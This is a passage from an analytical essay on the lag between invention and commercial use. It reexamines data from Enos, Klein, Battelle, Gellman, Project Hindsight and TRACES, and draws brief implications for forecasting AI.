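Xerography, the dry copying process used in office photocopiers, shows how hard it can be to choose the dates for measuring a lag. According to Xerox's *The Story of Xerography*, Chester Carlson applied for a patent on the principle in October 1937 and made the first image in October 1938. More than twenty companies turned him down between 1939 and 1944. Then Battelle, a nonprofit research institute, took up the work, and in 1947 it licensed the process to Haloid, a small maker of photographic paper that later became Xerox. Haloid brought out its first machine in 1949. It was slow and dirty as a copier, but it was a quick way to make master sheets for small office printing presses. The first convenient office copier, the 914, appeared in 1959.

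Enos dated the invention of xerography to 1937 and its first commercial use to 1950, a lag of 13 years. Klein's review, *From Invention to Commercialization*, reported two other estimates. A Battelle study counted from 1937 to 1959, a lag of 22 years. James Bright, who studied how firms manage innovation, found a lag of a little over 20 years. He counted from 1934, when he thought Carlson had started work, to when the business first broke even, between 1955 and 1957. Those early sales were for printing, and the office copier that Carlson wanted took about five more years, for a total of about 25.

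Enos, Battelle and Bright timed different things. Enos timed the first sale of anything that used the process. Battelle timed the product that made it famous, and Battelle (2010) still treats the 1949 machine as a step toward the 914. Bright timed how long someone had to pay for the work before it covered its yearly costs. His starting date is the most doubtful of the three. MIT Technology Review says that in 1934 the tedium of copying documents by hand made Carlson want a machine to do it, but that is when he saw the need, and the idea for a process came later. Counting from the first image to Haloid's first machine gives 11 years, less than half of Bright's longest figure.

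Estimates of the lag for crease-resistant fabrics differ even more. Enos gives 14 years, from 1918 to 1932, while Klein's table gives three, from 1929 to 1932. Both drew on the same collection of case histories, *The Sources of Invention*, by John Jewkes and two colleagues. Brooks's figure of 60 years of research on neural networks likewise depends on counting from 1943 rather than from a later milestone, such as the transformer.

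### The inventions nobody counted

Inventions that never sold have no lag, so they are missing from tables like Enos's. Enos chose his oil-refining processes because they had been very successful. The historian David Edgerton complains in *Invention*, a chapter of *The Shock of the Old*, that historians have written about the invention of only some of the technologies that later succeeded. He reports that owners have kept at most 10 percent of patents in force for the full term. Kline and Rosenberg add in *An Overview of Innovation* that the overwhelming majority of inventions recorded at the US Patent Office never reached the market.

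Suppose inventors come up with ten new products in 1940. Eight eventually go on sale, after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 18, 30 and 42 years, and the other two never do. The mean lag of the eight is 15 years. But a researcher who collects cases in 1955 will find only the first five, whose mean lag is six years. The three slow products look like failures in 1955, so the researcher leaves them out and gets an average that is much too short.

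The mean cannot include the two real failures, but the median can if the researcher counts their lags as longer than all the others. The median of all ten lags is 14 years, halfway between the fifth and sixth, while the median for the eight products that sold is nine. Someone who had just invented one of these products in 1940 and did not know whether it would sell should have used the 14-year median.

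Leaving out failures can also raise the mean, because some products go on sale quickly and flop, and historians rarely write about them. If two more of the 1940 inventions had gone on sale after a year and then disappeared, counting them would lower the mean from 15 years to 12.2. So the sceptics are right that counting only successes distorts the average, but they cannot tell in which direction without knowing how many slow products and quick flops are missing.

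### Cases that may not belong together

Enos picked his 35 products because their dates were easy to find, and the list includes the spinning jenny of the 1760s, streptomycin and the long-playing record. He warned that grouping different industries and periods together "may produce bias", since the industry, its stage of development and the size of the market may all affect the lag.

The average of a mixed class may describe nothing in it. If half the products in a class take about three years and half take about 25, the mean is 14 and no product takes anything like 14. Enos put the problem in a footnote as an equation. He had assumed that each lag followed

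lag = *a* + *u*,

where *a* is a constant and *u* is a random error that averages zero. But if the industry explains part of what looks like random error, it belongs in the equation as a factor of its own. The formula then becomes

lag = *f*(*a*, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ),

where the *x*'s are the industry, the size of the market and whatever else matters. A forecaster who knows these things about a new product and uses the overall average anyway is throwing away information.

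### Innovation without a start or a finish

Kline, an engineer, and Rosenberg, an economic historian, called it "a serious mistake" to treat an innovation as a well-defined thing that enters the economy on a precise date. They also criticized the linear model, in which innovation starts with research, and said that most innovations do not start that way. Engineers usually begin with a design and what they already know, and turn to research only when that knowledge fails. People invented and improved the bicycle, for example, without an adequate theory of why it stays upright.

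Their alternative, the chain-linked model, has five kinds of path, with the central one running from design through development and production to marketing. Feedback goes from users and later steps back to earlier steps. Any step can draw on stored knowledge, and on new research where necessary. Research sometimes leads directly to an invention, as it did with lasers, and new instruments and products help scientists. The self-driving cars that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which improved by being driven, fit the feedback part of this model well.

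If Kline and Rosenberg are right, the end date of a lag is as doubtful as its start. Britain introduced a commercial jet, the Comet, in the early 1950s, before the United States had one. A table of first sales would record the Comet, even though the American jets that followed won the market because they performed much better. Kline and Rosenberg also cite Enos's own measurements of four refining processes, which show that introducing the processes cut costs by an average of 1.5 percent a year and that later improvements to them cut costs by considerably more.

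Their history of synthetic rubber shows that a lag can depend on events unrelated to the technology. Scientists had largely finished the basic research before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars, so there was little reason to make the substitute until the Second World War cut off supplies. A table would show a lag of roughly three decades, but most of it depended on the price of natural rubber and on a war, neither of which a researcher could have learned about by studying synthetic rubber.

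Criticism of the linear model affects Enos's lags less than it may seem to. In 1991 Rosenberg wrote that "everyone knows" the model is dead, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3873* (2022). Godin observes in *The Linear Model of Innovation* that the model's critics rarely cite an original source for it. Enos's method doesn't depend on the model. It requires only two dates, and a product can have an earliest conception and a first sale however many times its designers started again. The criticism applies more to studies that measure from a scientific discovery. The point about later improvement does apply to Enos, because his lags end at first sale, when the product is usually at its worst.

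### Why timing is harder than prediction

In the essay *Timing Technology*, the writer Gwern makes a related argument from the history of computing, that people often predict correctly what a technology will do but are wrong by years or decades about when. Visitors to the MIT Media Lab in the 1980s heard descriptions of something close to the smartphone. Videophones appeared at the 1964 World's Fair in New York and then failed. People said this was because nobody wanted to be seen while on the phone, but in 2012 Gwern watched an aunt make a video call on her iPhone.

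Gwern argues that success depends on bottlenecks, such as the cost of screens, sensors and batteries, and that nobody knows exactly when the last one will disappear. Entrepreneurs keep trying too early because those who wait may lose the market to someone else, and most fail until one happens to try at the right moment. Even when the parts are available, the product may not appear right away. Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, said that someone could have built his headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but nobody was paying attention.

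One of Gwern's examples is artificial intelligence. In a 1969 poll, 35 of 42 AI researchers expected a machine with roughly adult human intelligence between 1979 and 2069. The AI researcher Donald Michie, who reported the poll, added that there was fair agreement that hardware was not the main obstacle. Gwern thinks the success of today's neural networks proved this wrong, and that the computers of the time were too weak by a factor of at least a million. The predicted dates may still turn out to be right, although many of the researchers were wrong about the role of hardware.

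Gwern's stories are subject to a version of the bias against failures. A prediction that came true at the wrong time makes a better story than one that came true on schedule, so a collection of stories cannot show how often forecasters get the timing wrong. Gwern is also writing mainly about entrepreneurs, who can go bankrupt by being three years early, whereas a government planning for the next 30 years can tolerate an error of that size. Gwern concedes that a steady trend, such as the growth in computing power, can fix the timing "to within a decade or so".

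### What a wide distribution can still do

One reply to the sceptics is that a forecaster does not need a precise average. Only one of Enos's 35 products, Freon, went on sale within two years of its invention, and only three took more than 30. Someone who knew only that a new product resembled these should doubt both a promise to sell it next year and a prediction that it will take 50 years. That leaves a wide range, but a narrower one than they would have without the record. Forecasters can also use the record to check a confident guess, as Kahneman's colleagues should have done with the seven to ten years that earlier curriculum teams took.

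Disputes over single dates affect a distribution less than they affect a single case. If Enos had given xerography a lag of 25 years instead of 13, and crease-resistant fabrics three instead of 14, the median for his 35 products would still be eight years and the mean would rise by less than a tenth of a year. But errors cancel only when they go in both directions. If he had ended every lag at the break-even point, as Bright did for xerography, nearly all would have been longer.

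A usable class therefore needs one rule for when lags start and end, and that rule has to match the forecaster's question. A forecaster who wants to know when an invention will first earn money should use lags that end at the first sale, as Enos's do. One who wants to know when offices will have good copiers should use lags that end where Battelle's do.

The class should also begin with a list of inventions and follow all of them, including those that have not gone on sale, so that the researcher can report the share that went on sale within a given time. In the 1940 example, five of the ten products went on sale within ten years, and that figure remains correct whatever happens to the others. Studying only the eight that eventually went on sale would give five out of eight, and a researcher in 1955 who studied only products already on sale would get five out of five.

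Finally, the class should separate cases by whatever makes lags long or short, as Enos's second equation does. At least some of the variation has causes a forecaster could check in advance. Klein reports that Battelle's researchers attributed the difference between the videotape recorder's six-year lag and the heart pacemaker's 32-year lag largely to whether the necessary technology already existed. But sorting 35 products by three yes-or-no questions gives eight groups of about four products each, which is too few to show the typical lag in any one group.

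## Estimates of the lag from the 1960s and 1970s

Much of the evidence for lags of more than ten years comes from a few lists of inventions that researchers compiled in the 1960s and 1970s. Average lags in these lists range from under four years to more than 18, and the largest list has some of the shortest averages.

Enos compiled two lists, one of inventions in oil refining and one of 35 products and processes from other industries. Klein, the director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto, published four more in 1977. Two of them, one of 20 chemical inventions and one of 27 electrical and mechanical inventions, combine a paper by Alfred Brown with the case histories in *The Sources of Invention* by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman. The other two cover seven Monsanto projects and nine innovations that Battelle had studied for the US National Science Foundation. In the mid-1970s, Gellman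 Research Associates dated nearly 500 innovations from five countries.

The figures for each list come from its individual lags where the researchers published them. Klein counted a product as a commercial success from the first year its profits covered that year's expenses.

| List | Number | The lag ends at | Mean (years) | Median (years) | Range (years) | Ten years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
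| Enos, oil refining | 11 | first commercial operation | 10.5 | 11 | 3–24 | 6 of 11 |
| Enos, other industries | 35 | first commercial use or sale | 13.6 | 8 | 1–79 | 14 of 35 |
| Klein, chemical inventions | 20 | commercial success | 10.1 | 8 | 3–39 | 9 of 20 |
| Klein, electrical and mechanical inventions | 27 | commercial success | not available | more than 10 | not available | more than half |
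| Battelle | 9 | first realization | 18.2 | 19 | 6–32 | 7 of 9 |
| Klein, Monsanto projects | 7 | commercial success | 12 | 10 | 6–22 | 5 of 7 |
| Gellman | 492 | market introduction | 3.6–8.4, by country and period | not available | under 1–81 | not available |

### The refinery processes

Refiners make gasoline by cracking, which means splitting large oil molecules into smaller ones. Enos studied nine cracking processes that came into use between 1913 and 1950, and traced each back to the one or two inventions that first revealed the idea. He named two inventions each for the Burton process, with lags of 24 years and three years, and the Dubbs process, so he had 11 lags for the nine processes. The Dubbs process entered commercial use in 1922. Jesse Dubbs had thought of cracking oil continuously in 1909, and Carbon Dubbs had thought of recirculating the uncracked oil in 1919, so the lags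 were 13 years and three years.

Enos printed a mean of 11.0 years for the 11 lags in his table, but they add up to 115 years, which gives a mean of 10.5. He also printed a mean of 12.8 years for nine lags, one for each process. If only the earlier invention is counted for the Burton and Dubbs processes, the nine lags add up to 109 years, and their mean is 12.1. Dividing 115 by nine gives 12.8, so Enos probably used the total for all 11 lags by mistake. His medians of 11 and 13 years are correct.

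These slips matter less than the choice of starting point. Counting the Burton and Dubbs lags only from the later invention in each case lowers the mean of the nine lags to 8.7 years and the median to nine.

The Fluid process raises the same difficulty. Enos gave it a lag of 13 years, counting from 1929, when the consultant W. W. Odell applied for a patent on a fluidized bed, a way of running chemical reactions in a bed of powder. Odell did not apply to extend the patent to cracking until 1936. By then the French inventor Eugene Houdry's process had just come into use, and oil companies led by Standard Oil of New Jersey set out to develop a competing one that avoided his patents. They succeeded in six years, opening their first plant in 1942. Thirteen years is the better estimate of how long the idea waited, but a determined group of rich companies needed only about six to develop the process.

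The median lag was 11 years for Enos's refinery processes and eight for the 35 products on his other list. Part of the gap may come from his dating. He measured the refining lags from the invention that first revealed a general idea, but the product lags from the first conception of something close to the commercial form, which usually comes later. The mean lag was shorter for refining, at 10.5 years against 13.6 for the products, because no refinery process took nearly as long as the fluorescent lamp.

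### The shape of the distribution

Enos had expected lags to follow a bell curve because he pictured each one as the sum of many independent steps. In a footnote he also considered the chance that an invention reaches the market at all. A project fails if it lacks money, a plant, workers or customers, so the chances of getting each one multiply. Three steps with an 80 percent chance each give 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

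When many random factors multiply in this way, the result tends to follow a *log-normal distribution*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This happens because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition, and the sum of many random quantities tends to follow a bell curve. A log-normal quantity is always positive, and a few of its values are very large.

Enos did not try this distribution on the lags themselves, but it fits them much better than the bell curve does. The natural logarithms of his 35 lags have a mean of 2.17 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.90. For a log-normal distribution with these values,

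median = e^2.17 ≈ 8.8 years

mean = e^(2.17 + 0.90²/2) ≈ 13.1 years.

The actual figures are 8 and 13.6. The distribution also implies that about three of the 35 lags should exceed 30 years, and three do. It fits the longest lags less well, since it implies that about one should exceed 50 years, and all three do.

Lags might behave like this because the steps are not independent. A product that needs an expensive material is slow to develop, slow to attract investors and slow to find customers. An obstacle that delays every step lengthens the whole lag in proportion, so the effects of several obstacles multiply, whereas Enos assumed that they add up.

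The gap between the mean and the median shrinks but remains when the fluorescent lamp is left out. Enos reported that without it the mean fell to 11.6 years (his table gives 11.7) and the standard deviation fell from 16.3 to 12.3. The six products that took more than 20 years account for 55 percent of all the years on the list, and 27 of the 35 products took less time than the mean.

Enos also concluded that lags vary less in refining than in industry as a whole. He compared 13.6 years for refining with 16.3 years for industry as a whole, but 13.6 is the mean lag for the 35 products, not a figure for refining. The standard deviation of the refinery lags is about six years, so his conclusion was right, and the difference is larger than he thought.

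### Lists that share their cases

These lists overlap. Enos took 23 of his 35 products from *The Sources of Invention*, which Klein also used, and eight of Klein's 20 chemical inventions also appear in Enos's tables. The economist Edwin Mansfield drew on Enos when he discussed the lag in his 1968 textbook *The Economics of Technological Change*. Citing Enos, Klein and Mansfield as three separate findings therefore means counting some of the same cases two or three times.

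Seven of the eight shared inventions come from Enos's list of 35, and four of them (nylon, DDT, streptomycin and polyester) have identical lags in the two sources. This is surprising because Klein was supposed to count up to the year when profits covered expenses. But his date of commercial success for nylon is 1939, the year of the first public sale. He explained that he estimated some of these dates from the general course of events because precise information on profits was not always available. At least part of his chemical list therefore seems to measure something close to Enos's lag, and some of its figures may understate how long a product took to cover its expenses.

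Klein wanted to inform the debate over how long patents should last. He defended Bright's proposition that technological innovation usually takes more than ten years and that 25 years is "not an uncommon time". A long lag is a good argument for a long patent, and Klein worked in a business that sold patent rights, which is a reason to check his figures.

He wrote that fewer than half of the 20 chemical inventions took less than ten years, but by his own dates 11 did. The mean is 10.1 years, or 8.6 without silicones, which took 39 years. The first half of Bright's proposition holds for Battelle's innovations, the Monsanto projects and the electrical and mechanical inventions, but fails for Enos's 35 products, only 14 of which took ten years or more. The lag was 25 years or more for five of Enos's products, one of the 20 chemical inventions, two of Battelle's nine innovations and none of the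 seven Monsanto projects.

Klein limited the proposition to "radical" innovations and conceded that the word's meaning varies by institution. That makes the proposition hard to refute, because a defender can always say that an invention that reached the market in three years was not radical enough to count. Klein did accept atomic weapons as an exception, because the US government paid for several approaches at once on a massive scale. He added that civilian nuclear power still took more than 20 years.

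### Battelle's nine innovations

Battelle's researchers measured the time from the first conception of an innovation to its first realization. Their nine cases were the heart pacemaker (32 years), hybrid corn (25), electrophotography (22), the video tape recorder (6), magnetic ferrites (22), hybrid small grains (19), Green Revolution wheat (16), organophosphorus insecticides (13) and the oral contraceptive (9). The median of 19 years is slightly higher than the mean of about 18, so a few extreme cases do not explain the high average. Six of the nine took 16 years or more, compared with six of Enos's 35.

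The end date explains little of the difference. Replacing Battelle's 22 years for electrophotography, the process behind xerography, with Enos's 13 would lower Battelle's mean only from 18.2 to 17.2 years.

Leaving out the three crops, which may have taken longer because a breeder has to wait for each generation to grow, would not shorten the average lag much either. The crops took 20 years on average, and the other six innovations took 17.3.

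The remaining explanation is the choice of cases. The National Science Foundation had commissioned Battelle to study how science and technology interact in innovation, and an invention with a long scientific history suits that purpose better than one that went from idea to sale in two years. Battelle may have chosen its cases for this reason, but that is a guess, and nine cases are too few to test it. Still, a forecaster estimating how long a typical invention takes should give Battelle's average little weight, because nobody chose the nine cases to be typical.

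### The largest sample

Gellman Research Associates started with about 1,300 major innovations that companies brought to market between 1953 and 1973. An international panel of experts rated them for technological, economic and social importance, and the firm studied the 500 that the panel rated highest. The published comparison covers 492 of these. The United States produced 319, Britain 85, Japan 34, West Germany 33 and France 21.

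The average lags were all under ten years. For American innovations, the average was 8.4 years for those that reached the market between 1953 and 1962 and 6.4 years for those that did so between 1963 and 1973. The averages for the same two periods were 5.5 and 5.6 years in West Germany, 7.5 and 7.3 in France, and 5.1 and 7.5 in Britain. Japan averaged 3.6 years in the later period and had too few innovations in the earlier one to calculate an average.

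The differences between countries are not very informative, because some of the groups are tiny. France had about ten innovations in each period. A single 80-year lag would raise the average of such a group by about seven years, and the longest lag in the study was 81 years. The American averages are more reliable because they are based on more than 300 innovations.

Gellman's list is important because of its size and how Gellman chose it. Enos preferred products whose dates were easy to find, which favors inventions with well-known and often dramatic histories. Gellman started with innovations from a fixed period and asked experts to pick the important ones, regardless of how good a story each made. Gellman's average lags were still much shorter than Enos's, so importance alone does not seem to make an invention slow to reach the market. The median was probably lower than the mean here too,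 since one lag reached 81 years.

The gap may have other causes. Gellman's innovations are more recent than most of Enos's, and Frank Lynn reported in 1966 that the average lag had fallen from 37 years early in the century to 14 after 1945. Invention dates are also often hard to determine, and a later starting point would shorten every lag in the list. But economists have found average lags of more than ten years in only some of their samples, and not in the largest.

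### Differences between industries

After "looking casually at the data", Enos judged that lags were shortest for mechanical innovations, longer for chemical and pharmaceutical ones, and longest for electronic ones. He did not list the products in each group, but most are easy to sort. There are roughly 15 mechanical products, nine chemical or pharmaceutical ones, and 11 electrical or electronic ones.

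Sorted this way, the median lags are six years for mechanical products, seven for chemical and eight for electrical, which matches Enos's order. The mean lags are 14.8, 7.1 and 17.4 years, which puts chemical products first. The cotton picker, at 53 years, and the gyro-compass, at 56, raise the mechanical mean, although most mechanical inventions had short lags. The order therefore depends on which average is used, and a one-year difference between medians is too small to mean much with groups of this size.

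Most of the 27 electrical and mechanical inventions in Klein's lists took more than ten years, which also casts doubt on Enos's view that mechanical inventions are the quickest. Chemical inventions are the most consistent group, with a median of seven years in Enos's list and eight in Klein's, though the two lists share several products.

In Gellman's data on 277 American manufacturing innovations, the average lag was shortest in the industries that spent the most on research and development relative to their sales, a factor that Enos did not consider. These industries were chemicals, machinery, electrical equipment, aircraft and scientific instruments, which spent an average of 8.2 percent of sales on it. The lag was longer in industries such as oil refining, rubber and motor vehicles, which spent 1.9 percent, and longest in industries such as food, textiles, paper and basic metals, which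 spent 0.6 percent. The order was the same in all three periods that Gellman compared.

This is better evidence than Enos's impression, but it has two possible explanations. Heavy research spending may bring products to market sooner, since a company with a large laboratory can solve problems that would stop a smaller one. Or companies may spend more on research in fields where they expect the results to sell soon, in which case adding money to a slow field would not shorten its lag.

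### Inventors who sold their own work

Enos also noticed that the lag seemed shorter when inventors tried to bring their own inventions to market than when they only revealed the general idea. If this effect is real, it suggests a short lag for AI, since the companies that develop the leading models also sell them.

Enos's 35 products offer a rough test of whether inventions reach the market sooner when the inventor's own firm sells them. Five came from a firm that carried the inventor's name: Gillette's safety razor, Hargreaves's spinning jenny, Watt's steam engine, Vickers's power steering and Harwood's self-winding watch. These took 7.4 years on average, and none took more than 11. The other 30 took 14.7 years on average. By contrast, the physicists Becquerel, Foucault and Lodge conceived the fluorescent lamp, the gyro-compass and electric precipitation, and other people brought these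 to market 79, 56 and 25 years later, respectively.

Much of this difference may come from where the count starts. In 1852 Foucault had an idea that nobody could yet turn into a useful compass, whereas Gillette had in mind a razor that he meant to sell. Inventors who sell their own inventions also have to do so within a working life, which rules out a lag as long as Becquerel's 79 years. The difference is smaller when measured by the median, which is six years for the five and eight for the other 30.

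The refinery inventions show the same pattern and how it arises. Burton, Carbon Dubbs and Houdry all helped turn their inventions into commercial processes, with lags of three, three and nine years, an average of five. The six inventions by people with little or no connection to the company that used them had an average lag of 13.2 years.

But Burton and Carbon Dubbs were improving on ideas from that second group. The first Burton plant came three years after Burton's invention and 24 years after that of the English chemists Dewar and Redwood, whose work he built on. Burton's lag is shorter partly because he started later. Leaving out both inventions for each of these two processes removes the overlap, and Houdry's lag of nine years then compares with an average of 10.5 years for the four remaining outsiders. That difference is small and depends on a single inventor.

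By the 1940s, most inventors in the industry were employees of the companies that used their work. The research department of the oil company Socony-Mobil, with help from Houdry's firm, invented two improved versions of Houdry's process, one with a moving bed of catalyst and one that lifted the catalyst with gas. The lags were 8 and 13 years, about the same as for the outsiders.

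## What Project Hindsight and TRACES traced

Enos and Klein counted forward from an invention to its sale. Two studies sponsored by US government agencies in the 1960s instead started with finished products, listed the advances each one relied on, and traced those advances to the people responsible. The Defense Department's Project Hindsight studied weapons and concluded that few of the advances were scientific. The National Science Foundation's TRACES, published in 1968, studied five civilian innovations and concluded that most of the advances came from research with no practical aim. The disagreement matters for lags because the wait for a product is usually much longer when counted from a scientific discovery than from an engineering improvement.

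### How Hindsight's teams worked

*Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), the final report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, covers 20 pieces of military equipment: seven missiles, two nuclear warheads, two torpedoes, two sea mines, a howitzer, an artillery cartridge, a field computer, a radar, a night-vision scope, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite. Most had a predecessor that did roughly the same job. The Minuteman II missile, for example, followed the Minuteman I.

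Teams of military scientists and engineers looked for anything in the new system that its predecessor had lacked. They asked the engineers who had used each advance where it came from, and the engineers usually named a document or a person. The teams then traced where that source had got it, and so on until they reached the originator. Each contribution counted as one research event, which the project defined as a new idea plus the work of examining or testing it. An advance might depend on one event or a long chain of them.

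The teams had about three months for each system. They documented 710 events, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering estimated that a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many. The number of events per system varied with the complexity of the equipment. The new howitzer, which was lighter than the old one and had about 40 percent more range, drew on only five to seven events, including a better steel and a way of welding aluminum. The improvements from Minuteman I to Minuteman II drew on about 50.

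The teams also limited how far back they looked. If the predecessor already used a cruder version of a technology, they stopped at the date of the predecessor's development. Otherwise they stopped at about 1945, though they accepted some scientific events from as early as 1935. The 1945 cutoff often fell less than 20 years before a system's development began, although writers often call it a 20-year window. The gap was nine years for the Bullpup missile, begun in 1954, and 16 for the C-141 transport aircraft, begun in 1961.

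### Nine percent science

Hindsight classified events by type of work. Science meant theoretical or experimental study of natural phenomena. Technology meant developing a new material, measuring how materials behave, or showing that an untried principle could do a particular job. Engineering meant doing a new job with established principles, devising a manufacturing technique, or building a complete component for the first time. Science made up 9 percent of the events, and technology and engineering made up the other 91 percent.

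Recent science had contributed little to the technology. Fewer than 16 percent of the technological events drew on science done after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. The teams found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way of doing something: the thermal battery, and the transistor together with other solid-state devices. Otherwise, scientists mostly helped by explaining why things engineers already used behaved as they did.

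Hindsight also measured the delay between an event and its use in weapons development. Basic research aimed at an assigned problem took about nine years from conception, and some basic research meant only to extend knowledge took 20 years or more. These delays end at the point when a weapon's developers took up the idea. Bullpup and the C-141 each needed about four more years to reach production or service, which suggests about 13 years from a directed scientific idea to equipment in use.

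Many events came too late to fit this sequence. About 41 percent of the events for the Lance missile and 60 percent for Minuteman II happened after development had begun. The developers of Bullpup, the C-141 and Lance all began after being assured that the necessary knowledge already existed, but the teams' charts showed that it did not. So a lag measured from a working concept can still include a lot of research.

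### TRACES and the 1850s

The Illinois Institute of Technology conducted TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science) for the National Science Foundation as a response to Hindsight. The five innovations it traced were the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (magnetic compounds used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable molecules by trapping them in a frozen, unreactive solid.

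The TRACES researchers set no cut-off date, and some of their traces reach back to the 1850s. Each ends when the innovation was introduced. The ferrites trace begins in 1895 with crystal chemistry and continues through work on telephones, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, with gaps of many years between some steps. Activity was greatest in the 1930s, and the trace ends in the early 1950s, when computer makers put ferrites to their first commercial use.

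TRACES classified events mainly by motive. *Non-mission* research sought understanding without special regard for any application. *Mission-oriented* research gathered information for a specific application before anyone designed a prototype. *Development and application* covered prototypes and designs meant for the market. About 70 percent of the events were non-mission research, and these were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The table gives the share of each kind of research that scientists had done by three dates.

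| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research already done | Mission-oriented research already done |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

If the events were spread evenly within each ten-year period, the median non-mission event happened about 25 years before the innovation and the median mission-oriented event about 15 years before.

### What a 20-year window does to these figures

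If the TRACES researchers had looked back only 20 years from each innovation, they would have missed 70 percent of the non-mission events. Half of the remaining events happened 10 to 20 years before the innovation and half in the last ten years, so the median lag would have dropped from about 25 years to ten. For mission-oriented research, it would have dropped from 15 years to about eight. The cutoff alone would have made the lags look about half as long.

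Hindsight's nine-year figure is close to these shortened ones, and its search window is a good reason to suspect that the figure is too low. The teams did not look for technology from before 1945, so no technological event could have a lag of more than about nine years before Bullpup's development began. The earlier cutoff for science, 1935, helps only partly, since it was still just 19 years before Bullpup.

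The window also changes the mix of events. About 70 of every 100 events in TRACES were non-mission research, and a 20-year window would keep 21 of these. It would keep at least 19 of the other 30, and perhaps nearly all of them, because development work comes late. Non-mission research would then make up between 41 and 53 percent of the remaining events. That is much less than 70 percent but still far above Hindsight's 9 percent, so the window cannot explain the whole difference between the two studies.

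### Definitions, cases and sponsors

Part of the remaining gap comes from the definitions. If a chemist made a new ceramic out of curiosity, the work could count as technology in Hindsight, because it produced a material, and as non-mission research in TRACES, because of the motive. The TRACES researchers also had a lot of discretion, since a different team classified the events for each innovation without detailed common rules.

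Hindsight's staff looked at motives separately. They judged that in 98 percent of the scientific events, the scientist was responding mainly to a known problem, which leaves only one or two events out of 710 driven purely by curiosity. But they counted work as mission-oriented if it addressed any identifiable general problem, whereas TRACES required a specific application. Research on why metals crack, done for aircraft in general, could therefore be mission-oriented in Hindsight and non-mission in TRACES.

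The choice of cases probably made at least as much difference. Hindsight compared each weapon with its predecessor and left out everything the two had in common. Its count for Minuteman II excluded any science that Minuteman I already used, even if neither missile could have flown without it. TRACES mostly chose new kinds of things, with no close predecessor whose contribution had to be subtracted.

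The result also depends on what the searchers are looking for. J. H. Brown's *A review of the research origins of the LANCE weapon system*, done at Battelle at the Army Missile Command's request as a supplement to Hindsight, retraced one of Hindsight's missiles. It described 57 events and classed 46 of them, or 81 percent, as research, with 24 of those concerning solid-state components. The two searches gave very different impressions of where the missile came from, though Brown had set out to find research contributions and may have meant something broader by "research" than Hindsight meant by "science".

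Both sponsors had a stake in the results. The Defense Department, which sponsored Hindsight, wanted to know whether its research spending was paying off, while the National Science Foundation, which sponsored TRACES, existed largely to fund basic science. According to the journalist Daniel Greenberg, a draft of Hindsight's 1966 interim report called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small". After the Foundation and the White House's Office of Science and Technology expressed concern, the Defense Department changed the passage to emphasize that science had contributed most when it was directed at a need.

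In 2019, defenders of Hindsight argued that its window was long enough. They noted that for each weapon, the number of events falls going back more than about five years before development. If the window were too short, the number should still be rising at its edge. This argument is only moderately persuasive. The teams relied heavily on interviews, and people forget or die, so older events are harder to find. Even if engineering events do decline, there could be a separate peak of scientific events further back, as in TRACES.

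They also suggested, more convincingly, that basic science matters most when a new kind of product first appears and much less when engineers improve an existing kind. If so, Hindsight and TRACES could both be right about the cases they studied. This explanation fits both sets of results, but five innovations and 20 weapons, none chosen at random, are not enough to confirm it.

### Counting the transistor once

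Hindsight gave every event equal weight, so the invention of the transistor counted as much as a better way to weld aluminum. Kreilkamp, a philosopher at the National Science Foundation, criticized this in a scathing review. The transistor transformed computers, which transformed weapons, so counting it as one event out of 710 makes science look less important than it was.

The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering defended treating improvements in different components as equally valuable, because a missile's guidance computer needed all of them. A transistor would have been little use in the computer if the capacitors had been large, leaky and soaked in wax, or if the power had come from lead batteries.

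That argument shows that each improvement was necessary, but they can still differ greatly in difficulty and in how many other products they make possible. If one laboratory had failed to improve the capacitor, another might have managed it within a year or two, while a substitute for the transistor would have been much harder to find. Hindsight's staff singled out the transistor as one of the few advances that gave engineers a new approach.

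If a weapon needs all its parts, it cannot appear until the last one is ready. Its date therefore depends on the latest necessary event, and the average age of all the events is a poor guide to how long the next weapon will take.

Equal weighting also could not correct for science that was never counted as an event. Engineers learned much of their science as students or looked it up in handbooks, and many of the references they used most were at least 15 years old. Hindsight found that, on average, engineers were most productive about 10 to 15 years after graduating. So physics that entered university courses in 1950 might have its greatest effect on weapons in the early 1960s, through engineers who could no longer name its source. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering conceded that people ignorant of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids would hardly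 have invented the transistor.

### Where to start the clock

The measured lag for ferrites depends heavily on the starting point. Ferrites took more than 50 years to reach commercial use, counting from the crystal chemistry of 1895, where TRACES began. Battelle's later study counted from the first conception of the innovation and found a lag of 22 years. For much of the longer period, nobody was trying to build a computer memory because electronic computers did not exist.

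Measuring the lag from basic science also leaves no natural starting point. Engineers began seriously considering a navigation satellite in late 1957 or early 1958, and the first fully operational one went into orbit about six years later, in December 1963. It let ships find their position from the Doppler shift in its radio signal, an effect Christian Doppler described in 1842. Counting from 1842 would make the lag 121 years, though for most of that time nobody could have put a satellite into orbit.

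TRACES is the better guide to when today's curiosity-driven research might lead to products. If it does lead to one, a wait of 20 to 30 years would not be unusual. Neither study shows how likely research is to lead to a product, because both started with successful products and traced only the research behind them.

A forecast that starts from a working concept should not include the years of earlier science, which have already passed. Hindsight's nine-year average is closer to the right figure, but it comes from a search that cut off long lags, and it leaves out the roughly four years of development that followed.

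The 60 years of neural network research that Brooks counts from 1943 are a lag of the kind TRACES measured. That lag doesn't apply to products built on today's language models, which already work. It is more relevant to AI that would need scientific ideas nobody has had yet, although a forecaster wouldn't know whether the lag had begun.

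## Whether lags shortened over the twentieth century

Most of the lags that Enos, Klein and Battelle's researchers collected ended before 1960, so they may be out of date as a guide to AI. People in the 1960s believed that inventions were reaching the market faster than they used to, and a US government commission published figures that seemed to prove it. Later researchers disagreed with one another, partly because they timed different intervals and partly because the newest inventions are hard to time.

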